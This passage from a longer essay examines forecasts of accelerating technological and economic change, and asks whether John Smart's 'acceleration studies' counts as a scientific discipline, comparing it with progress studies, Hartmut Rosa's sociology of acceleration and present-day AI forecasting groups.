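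In the thought experiment, one imagines a different history that is plausible by the standards of biology, economics and other sciences. Either the past data that went into the model are different but the event it predicts is much the same, or the event is different but the data are unchanged. If either kind of history is easy to imagine, the model has left out something important.

Armstrong found it easy to imagine histories in which Kurzweil's milestone curve fails. The Toba eruption in Indonesia about 74,000 years ago might have killed all humans. If it had, the earlier milestones would have kept their dates, but nobody would have invented the computer. Different climates or asteroid impacts could also have changed the dates of many earlier milestones without making AI any harder to build later. He drew a similar conclusion about Hanson's growth modes, because farming might have started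 much earlier if there had been better crops and more animals suitable for domestication.

This is a good objection to the curve's predicted date, but almost any of these changes would leave the curve hyperbolic. People in another history would list different turning points, but if they spaced them in the usual way, the list would still give a hyperbola. The shape's resilience can therefore be a bad sign, because a pattern that would appear whatever happened may describe how people make lists rather than how history works.

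Moore's law seemed much harder to break. Armstrong imagined that Intel had gone bankrupt early, that silicon was scarce, or that nobody had discovered how to print circuits with light. None of these changes would clearly have stopped the trend, because other companies, materials or methods might have taken over. In reality, chipmakers had kept it going through several recessions and major changes in how people used computers.

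One reader objected that Armstrong had used asteroids and extinction against the other two models but only business troubles against Moore's law, even though an asteroid in 1985 would also have stopped progress in chips. Armstrong replied that he had used the kinds of event each model already covered. Kurzweil's curve runs through several mass extinctions, so one more shouldn't ruin it, while the comparable shocks for Moore's law are economic. He accepted that a worldwide communist takeover might have ended the trend, in which case the law would apply only to market economies.

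His reply is reasonable, but it doesn't remove the unevenness, because Armstrong still chose which changes to imagine. A more revealing change would have been to keep the number of chip researchers at its 1971 level. By Bloom's figures, doubling chip density took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971, so without the extra researchers, a doubling that took two years would have taken about 36 years. Moore's law survives many accidents only if companies keep spending more on research. The thought experiment is most useful for finding hidden conditions like this one. It can't give a probability, because people disagree about which alternative histories are plausible.

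### Philosophical and historical objections

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that the boldest forecasts need far better evidence than anyone has offered. He examines the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become vastly more intelligent than people. He grants that AI may approach human intelligence and questions only the growth that is supposed to follow. In one model of this growth, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and becomes infinite after 18 months.

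Thorstad considers such growth improbable from the start, so he thinks a few suggestive arguments can't make it likely. Its supporters have to show that the growth will begin and that it will continue while intelligence rises by several powers of ten. He cites world population as a warning, and he expects AI researchers to face the same diminishing returns as everyone else.

Thorstad also objects to the unit of measurement. If computing hardware doubles in capacity every two years, it improves about 33-million-fold in fifty years, and he asks in what sense machines could have become 33 million times more intelligent. According to *Summary*, an online digest of his paper, he concludes that better hardware has brought diminishing gains in intelligence. Bostrom had assumed that improvement would get easier as systems became more capable.

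The best reply is that accelerating growth looks improbable compared with the past 150 years, but steady growth is the exception over the past ten thousand. Davidson argues that acceleration could return if AI supplied the missing labour.

Falling research yields don't settle the question either, because the feedback threshold already allows for them. Since Thorstad wrote, METR has found some evidence that AI has begun to speed up its own development, but that evidence covers about one year and a doubling of pace. The data available now can't meet Thorstad's demand for evidence that growth can last through many more doublings. His argument is much weaker against modest forecasts, and he says the economic claims Nordhaus studied deserve serious attention.

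*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues more broadly that disagreements about AI's future depend on three questions that science can't settle: whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead one can sensibly predict, and whether technology will accelerate, grow steadily or stagnate. On this view, people answer these questions from their beliefs about history, even when they present the answers as technical expertise.

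Fisher and Severini object that Modis was just as quick as Kurzweil to assume that very different processes follow one shape, in his case the S-curve. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at about 72%, but in the United States it is now about 92%. Fisher and Severini acknowledge that Modis had warned that his forecast was only indicative.

That example partly undermines their claim that such questions are beyond science. Modis predicted the number of internet users, and counts of actual users showed that he was wrong. Researchers can likewise test whether a given measure will grow faster over the next ten years, though they may be unable to determine whether technology will accelerate forever.

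Fisher and Severini are more persuasive about how forecasts affect events. Companies and governments that believe powerful AI is inevitable will race to build it first, which makes the belief more likely to come true. Von Foerster, by contrast, wanted a forecast alarming enough to make people prevent what it predicted. In either case, the result doesn't cleanly test the model, because the forecast influenced it. Fisher and Severini also accept that the case for transformation is not impossible, and they blame universities for leaving long-term questions to people in the technology industry.

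### What a fair test would fix in advance

Many of these disputes arose because someone made an important choice after seeing the results. A fair test would begin with a quantity, a unit and a named source of data. Unlike "progress", world output qualifies, provided the forecaster says how to handle inflation and later revisions. Milestones could qualify if historians who didn't know the theory chose and dated the events.

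The forecaster would then publish the full equation, including its error process, and the last date of the data used to fit it. The model should give a probability for every possible result, because a forecast that gives only a date for a singularity cannot be checked until that date.

A test also needs a second model that forecasts the same quantity. The AI Futures Project's model gave less than a 4% chance to the speed-up that METR's estimates later implied. If another model had given it 40%, the result would have shifted the odds between them more than tenfold. Without a second forecast, the result shows that the first model did badly but not which alternative did better. For world output, one could compare Roodman's hyperbola, Hanson's modes and steady growth of 3% a year. Using the same scoring rule at several agreed dates would prevent anyone from choosing a year that favors one model.

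The comparison should also specify how to weight different periods. The years from 1970 to 2019 make up 0.4% of the time since 10,000 BCE but contain about a sixth of all the doublings in Roodman's output series. Half a century of steady growth is therefore substantial evidence against acceleration if periods are weighted by doublings, but only a brief pause if they are weighted by years. Doublings seem the better choice because these theories usually link the pace of change to the size of the economy, but forecasters should commit to that choice before they know which side it favours.

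Forecasters also need to define a forecast's conditions beforehand. Several AI forecasts reasonably assume that nobody deliberately slows development, but without a definition of a slowdown, a forecaster could cite almost any new law or delayed release to excuse a wrong prediction.

The Stanford tracker already meets several of these requirements. It names its data, models random errors and publishes the thresholds for each grade. Its published rules don't specify how many strong results would amount to a transformation, or whether productivity should count for more than software's share of investment. The researchers also wrote the rules after seeing several years of the data they now grade, so only results that arrive after publication can test a forecast.

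## Whether acceleration studies is a discipline

No university department is responsible for testing these models fairly. Demographers have little reason to check a forecast about computer chips, and few economists would referee a list of milestones that starts with the Big Bang. John Smart wanted to create a field whose researchers would do both.

### Smart's programme

According to Edge's page *John Smart*, Smart started SingularityWatch.com, a multidisciplinary website about the pace of change, in 1999. In 2003 he set up a nonprofit called the Institute for Accelerating Change, later renamed the Acceleration Studies Foundation. The foundation defines its subject as "the scientific study of accelerating change as a universal process".

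The organisation held its first conference at Stanford University in September 2003. Most of the speakers named in KurzweilAI's *Accelerating-change conference announced* (2003) came from business and popular writing, including a venture capitalist, the chief technology officer of Sun Microsystems and the publisher Tim O'Reilly. The press release, Nanotechnology Now's *Technological Acceleration* (2003), included the question of whether acceleration was "a hidden law of nature" and advertised a debate between Kurzweil, the biologist Michael Denton and the innovation theorist Ilkka Tuomi. About 300 people came, according to an attendee's blog post, *accelerating change 2003* (2003). Kurzweil was due to appear by 3D video link from Boston, but the link failed.

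Smart had already answered the question in the press release. In another announcement, from Nanotechnology Now (2003), he said his organisation existed because "accelerating change is a fact". That is an awkward starting point for a science, which would first have to find out whether change accelerates, and in what.

The later conferences were more about particular technologies than about whether acceleration has laws. The second, in 2004, was about virtual worlds, and the third covered AI and "intelligence amplification", the use of technology to make people more capable. In *Accelerating Change 2005* (2005), the Acceleration Studies Foundation promised analysis and forecasting alongside action plans.

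### One process from black holes to computers

Smart's theory runs from the first galaxies and supermassive black holes to today's learning computers. He thinks the most complex systems in the universe change ever faster because they keep moving "inward", through two trends. In densification, a system does its work with less space, time, energy and matter. In dematerialization, information and simulation replace physical activity, as when engineers crash a simulated car instead of a real one. The Acceleration Studies Foundation expects the same process on every planet with intelligent life, and concludes that advanced civilisations will explore "inner space" instead of outer space.

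Densification explains a good deal about computer chips. A smaller transistor uses less material and energy and switches faster, so for decades shrinking transistors made computing both cheaper and faster. It is much harder to see what connects this to the formation of galaxies or the evolution of life. Gravity pulls gas into galaxies whether or not that makes anything more efficient, and natural selection has often favoured larger animals. To show that these are all one process, the theory would need a common cause, or at least an equation linking their rates. The foundation's summary contains neither an equation nor a dated forecast. Its claim about other planets can't be checked, because we know of only one planet with life.

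Heylighen also reduces acceleration to a single process, doing more with less. He calls it ephemeralization, a word he takes from the designer Buckminster Fuller. Resources are scarce, so whoever gets the same result from fewer of them tends to win, whether the competitors are bacteria, car makers or religions. This theory at least gives a cause, variation followed by selection, but it applies only where things compete. Heylighen also describes the trends as "mostly qualitative" and thinks they can be only partly quantified. It is hard to think of a measurement that would distinguish his theory from Smart's.

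The foundation claims that performance improves fastest in the technologies that miniaturize and virtualize fastest, which could be tested now. The rates that Farmer and Lafond collected seem to fit, since transistors got cheaper much faster than solar modules, which have to stay large enough to catch sunlight. But for chips, shrinking the components is much of what improvement means, so a proper test would measure how fast each technology shrinks separately from how fast it improves, and would need dozens of technologies. The foundation has proposed a project and conference on why performance curves rise at such different rates, and is still looking for a sponsor.

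### What became of it

In 2008 the foundation started a research community called Evo-Devo Universe. The name comes from evolutionary developmental biology, and the community treats the universe as partly evolutionary (creative and unpredictable) and partly developmental (predictable, like an embryo's growth). In 2015 the foundation added Foresight University, which teaches people to think about the future. The research community became the Evo-Devo Institute in 2024, and the foundation is now the institute's subsidiary.

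The Acceleration Studies Foundation reports that its focus has also broadened, from acceleration to the foresight and actions that help groups adapt and flourish. After more than twenty years, it candidly admits that "science has yet to validate" the processes it thinks drive acceleration, including densification and dematerialization. Yet in the same statement it presents the inner-space future as something "the data show".

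### What a discipline needs

There is no official test for whether a field is a discipline. The encyclopedia of the International Society for Knowledge Organization (ISKO) warns that people often use the word "discipline" without defining it well. Krishnan (2009), in *What are Academic Disciplines?*, proposed six characteristics: an object of research, a body of accumulated knowledge about it, theories and concepts that organise the knowledge, a technical language, research methods, and a presence in universities. A field that makes numerical forecasts also needs agreement among its members on how to measure the object, and methods that can settle disputes.

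Acceleration studies has trouble with the first mark. Economists study economies whether they are growing, stagnating or shrinking. But a series of numbers may accelerate for a while and then stop, so a field defined by acceleration keeps gaining and losing cases. World population would have belonged to the field in 1960 and dropped out by 1980. Smart's idea of a "leading edge" makes this worse. If population growth slows while computing speeds up, one can say the edge has moved from people to machines. Some series is always speeding up, so no slowdown could count against the theory.

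The field has no common measure, because each family of models counts a different quantity and nobody can convert one into another. These quantities also don't move together. The growth rate of world population peaked in the 1960s, while chip density went on doubling for decades. If both come from one process, a theory of that process should be able to predict such differences.

Researchers have settled some disputes about acceleration, but with methods from other fields. Census counts refuted von Foerster's equation, and statisticians showed how far to trust a cost trend by testing forecasts against past data. Smart and Huebner did not settle their own dispute about whether innovation was declining, because neither could count innovations that nobody notices.

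The results accumulate, at least in part. Roodman built on Kremer's model, and Davidson built on Roodman's. Jones's idea equation led to Bloom's measurements of research productivity, which led to the threshold that AI forecasters now argue about. Each step used the one before and corrected something in it. But economists and AI forecasters did this work, and they didn't need Smart's theory to do it. Work on milestones has built up more slowly, since Korotayev and Bellina's group both analysed the same two lists.

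The Acceleration Studies Foundation's *How ASF Benefits You* describes one undergraduate course in personal and global foresight, at a private university in Arizona. It lists graduate courses in "Acceleration and Development Studies" only among planned projects.

More courses wouldn't necessarily have settled whether acceleration studies is a discipline. The foundation now works mainly within futures studies, an older and much larger field with graduate programmes and international associations. Kristóf and Nováky write in *The Story of Futures Studies* that it had become an academic discipline by the 1960s, but Marien (2010) argued in *Futures-thinking and identity* that it isn't a discipline, a field or even a discourse. If specialists can still disagree about futures studies after half a century, the much smaller acceleration studies can hardly qualify as a discipline on the strength of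 its institutions. It is also weak in its object, measures and methods, which matter more for a science.

### The gap between departments

Even so, Smart identified a gap. The two people who debated online whether Hanson's growth modes would forecast better than a hyperbola didn't run the test. The test would have required some economic history, some statistics and several months of work, and it's not obvious which journal would have published the result.

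The same mistakes also recur in different literatures. Every hyperbolic growth curve reaches infinity at a finite date, and that date has misled people fitting curves to population, milestones and patents. Someone who had read across the families of models would know to distrust it. Good methods also spread slowly between these literatures, even though anyone who plots the growth of computing could use Farmer and Lafond's error bars.

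This is a good argument for comparing the models, but doing so doesn't require a discipline. Existing fields already study the subject, and most of them have their own journals or associations.

| What the curve measures | Existing field | Institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | Demography | Census offices, United Nations projections |
| World output | Growth economics and economic history | *Journal of Economic Growth*, since 1996 |
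| Gaps between major events | Big History | International Big History Association, since 2010 |
| Cost and performance of technologies | Technological forecasting | *Technological Forecasting and Social Change*, since 1969 |
| Papers and scientists | Science of science | *Scientometrics*, since 1978 |
| Pace of AI progress | AI forecasting | METR, Epoch AI, AI Futures Project |

Technological forecasting is the existing field that comes closest to acceleration studies. Its main journal published Modis's 28 milestones, Huebner's claim that innovation had peaked, Smart's reply to Huebner, and the tests by Nagy's group for faster-than-exponential growth. These researchers disagree even about whether acceleration is happening, but they could argue about it in the same journal. Technological forecasters also study trends that slow down or stop, so their field, unlike acceleration studies, would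 still have a subject if growth leveled off.

Big History is closer to Smart in scope. It teaches the past from the Big Bang to the present as one story, and the historian David Christian began a university course in it in Sydney in 1989. A big historian can tell that story without claiming that the pace of change follows a law. Those who do claim this, such as Korotayev, depend on lists of milestones, and the field has no agreed rule for choosing the milestones.

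### Progress studies

In July 2019 Patrick Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, and the economist Tyler Cowen called in *The Atlantic* for a new discipline to study progress, by which they meant the economic, technological, scientific, cultural and organisational advances that have raised living standards over the past couple of centuries. In *We need a new science of progress*, a post about the article, Cowen (2019) quoted their complaint that existing scholarship on the subject was "highly fragmented". They wanted the new field to resemble medicine more than biology, treating the patient as well as understanding the disease.

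Collison and Cowen thought progress might need help, whereas Smart thought it was speeding up by itself and that people should prepare for it. Collison describes their essay as in some ways a sequel to an article he had written with the physicist Michael Nielsen, which argued that science was producing less for the money spent on it.

The usual reply to Patrick Collison and Tyler Cowen was that the discipline already existed. Pepinsky (2019), in *Failure Studies*, guessed that most political scientists, economists and sociologists would respond with a tired "yes, Tyler". *Progress Studies and other Merry-Go-Rounds*, in Lady Science, described the proposal as a reinvention of any one of two dozen existing fields. *Can progress studies contribute to knowledge?*, written by historians for The Conversation, cited a precedent from 1668, when Joseph Glanvill of the Royal Society published a history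 of useful knowledge to encourage more of it. The article also raised the question of who benefits from progress and who is harmed, citing the draining of the English fens in the seventeenth century, which destroyed local environments and ways of life.

The most useful answer came from the economist Diane Coyle (2019), who agreed that many economists already study why the Industrial Revolution happened or why some firms are more productive than others, and repeated a colleague's joke that sociology was "Progress Studies 1.0". But she argued that universities reward people for publishing in narrow specialities, so questions that cross departments get neglected. Her example was automation, which hurt the typical worker in the first Industrial Revolution but came with high employment and widely shared prosperity in the mid-twentieth century. She thought the reasons for this difference were curiously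 underexplored. The same defence works for comparing growth models, since departments can study every part of a question without anyone putting the parts together.

Nintil's *Progress in progress* counted eight early manifestos or responses that at least partly approved of progress studies, against a hostile reception on Twitter, mostly from historians and anthropologists. Technology Liberation Front's *What is Progress Studies?* (2019) suggested that the field could be a science, though perhaps an inexact one. The magazine *Works in Progress* and a Washington think tank, the Institute for Progress, followed within a few years.

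None of this produced an agreed measure of progress. Coyle had warned that growth in gross domestic product leaves out much of what people value, and that objection still stands. Yet progress studies has been far more successful than acceleration studies. *Progress studies*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, calls it an intellectual movement, which seems right. A movement can do useful work on drug approval or research grants without a law of history, but Smart's programme claims that there is such a law, so it needs evidence for it.

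### Rosa's sociology of acceleration

The German sociologist Hartmut Rosa also set out to make acceleration a subject of study, and he did so within an existing discipline. In *Social Acceleration*, published in German in 2005, he argues that speeding up is the central feature of modern life. The book's chapter *What is Social Acceleration?* distinguishes three things that people tend to confuse. Technical acceleration is the deliberate speeding up of transport, communication and production. Acceleration of social change means that jobs, families, fashions and political loyalties change more often. Acceleration of the pace of life means that people fit more activities into each day and feel short of time.

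Rosa finds no direct logical or causal connection between the three kinds of acceleration. Faster machines should give people more free time. If speed doubles, a trip that took an hour takes half an hour. People run short of time only if they also travel more. If the distance triples while speed doubles, the trip takes ninety minutes. An American study of 2,406 people in 1975 found a similar pattern with household appliances. Owners of washing machines spent four minutes a day more at home than people without them, and owners of dishwashers spent one minute more. The study only compares households, and people with larger families may be more likely to buy the machines, but it shows why one can't infer the pace of life from a technology's performance curve.

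This distinction is a serious problem for Smart's view that all acceleration is one process. Rosa has examined a single kind of society over a few centuries, a tiny part of what Smart wants to cover, and even there he needs a separate argument to connect the different kinds of acceleration.

Rosa also defines acceleration differently, as an increase in quantity per unit of time, so a quantity that adds a little more each year qualifies. Steady exponential growth counts as acceleration under this definition, whereas the claim that Roodman tests requires the percentage growth rate to rise. Two researchers using these different definitions could agree on every figure and still disagree about whether the economy was accelerating.

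Social change is the hardest of the three to measure. Radio took 38 years to reach 50 million listeners, television took 13 to reach as many viewers, and the internet took about four. Rosa doesn't accept such figures as proof that society as a whole is changing faster, because sociologists haven't agreed which innovations count as fundamental. He quotes the social psychologist Marie Jahoda, who called defining the rate of change "an as yet unsolved problem in the social sciences". He proposes asking instead whether the present is getting shorter, by which he means the period over which people's experience remains a reliable guide to what to expect. The idea is attractive, but somebody still has to decide when experience has stopped being reliable.

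The pace of life is easier to check, and the evidence is against him, at least in the United States. Brad Aeon analysed time-use data from more than 236,000 Americans between 2003 and 2019 and found that people came to do fewer different activities a day, move between places less often and sleep longer. The share who said they always felt rushed fell from 31% in 2004 to 22% in 2016. Internet access was associated with a slower pace of life. Trends in other rich countries were mixed, with people reporting faster work in some and slower work in others.

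Vostal (2021) points out in *Social Acceleration* that being busy is a sign of status, so people answering surveys may say they are busy in order to seem important. The fall in how rushed people say they feel could therefore mean that fewer people now boast of being busy. But records of how people spent their days showed the same trend, which makes a real slowdown more likely. Sixteen years of data from one country can't refute a theory about two centuries of modern life, but they do count against the common assumption that faster technology must make daily life more hectic.

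Vostal accepts that modern societies have sped up but thinks theorists exaggerate how uniform and how unpleasant the change is. A single mother and a software engineer are short of time in different ways, and some people enjoy the rush. He wants more fieldwork, and had done about 550 hours of it himself at two large European research facilities. Torres, who is sympathetic to the theory, lists two similar objections in *Theorizing Social Acceleration* (2026), that it treats acceleration as universal and that it dwells on the harm. Torres notes that in Latin America, people who criticise the speed of mining and economic expansion may also want faster political reform. In *Life in the fast lane?*, the sociologist Judy Wajcman warned that without detailed empirical studies it would be hard to tell social science from science fiction.

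Rosa's theory has fared better than Smart's, even though some of the data contradict it. Rosa treated his three kinds of acceleration separately, so a slowdown in one of them can help test the theory, and sociologists already had time diaries and surveys they could use to look for one.

### What the AI forecasters have taken over

METR, Epoch AI and the AI Futures Project now have paid staff doing part of what Smart wanted done in 2003. They have units that others can use, such as the length of a coding task or computing power per dollar, though they argue about what the units mean. The AI Futures Project has also graded its own predictions and revised its model.

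These groups also inherited work on the longer history. Open Philanthropy wanted to know when AI might transform the economy, which led Roodman and Davidson to ask how growth had behaved over ten thousand years. Their work may be the closest anyone has come to studying several of the families together, but milestones and the growth of the scientific literature mattered only as far as they helped answer that practical question about AI.

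Their subject is therefore much narrower than Smart's, and their data span a short period. METR's task lengths cover only seven years of one technology, while demographers have population estimates spanning centuries.

Another difficulty is that outsiders cannot repeat METR's measurement of the speed-up at Anthropic, because it relied partly on unreleased models. METR itself can repeat it next year only if Anthropic lets METR's staff back in. By contrast, anyone can extend Roodman's output series or the technology records of Nagy's group from published figures.
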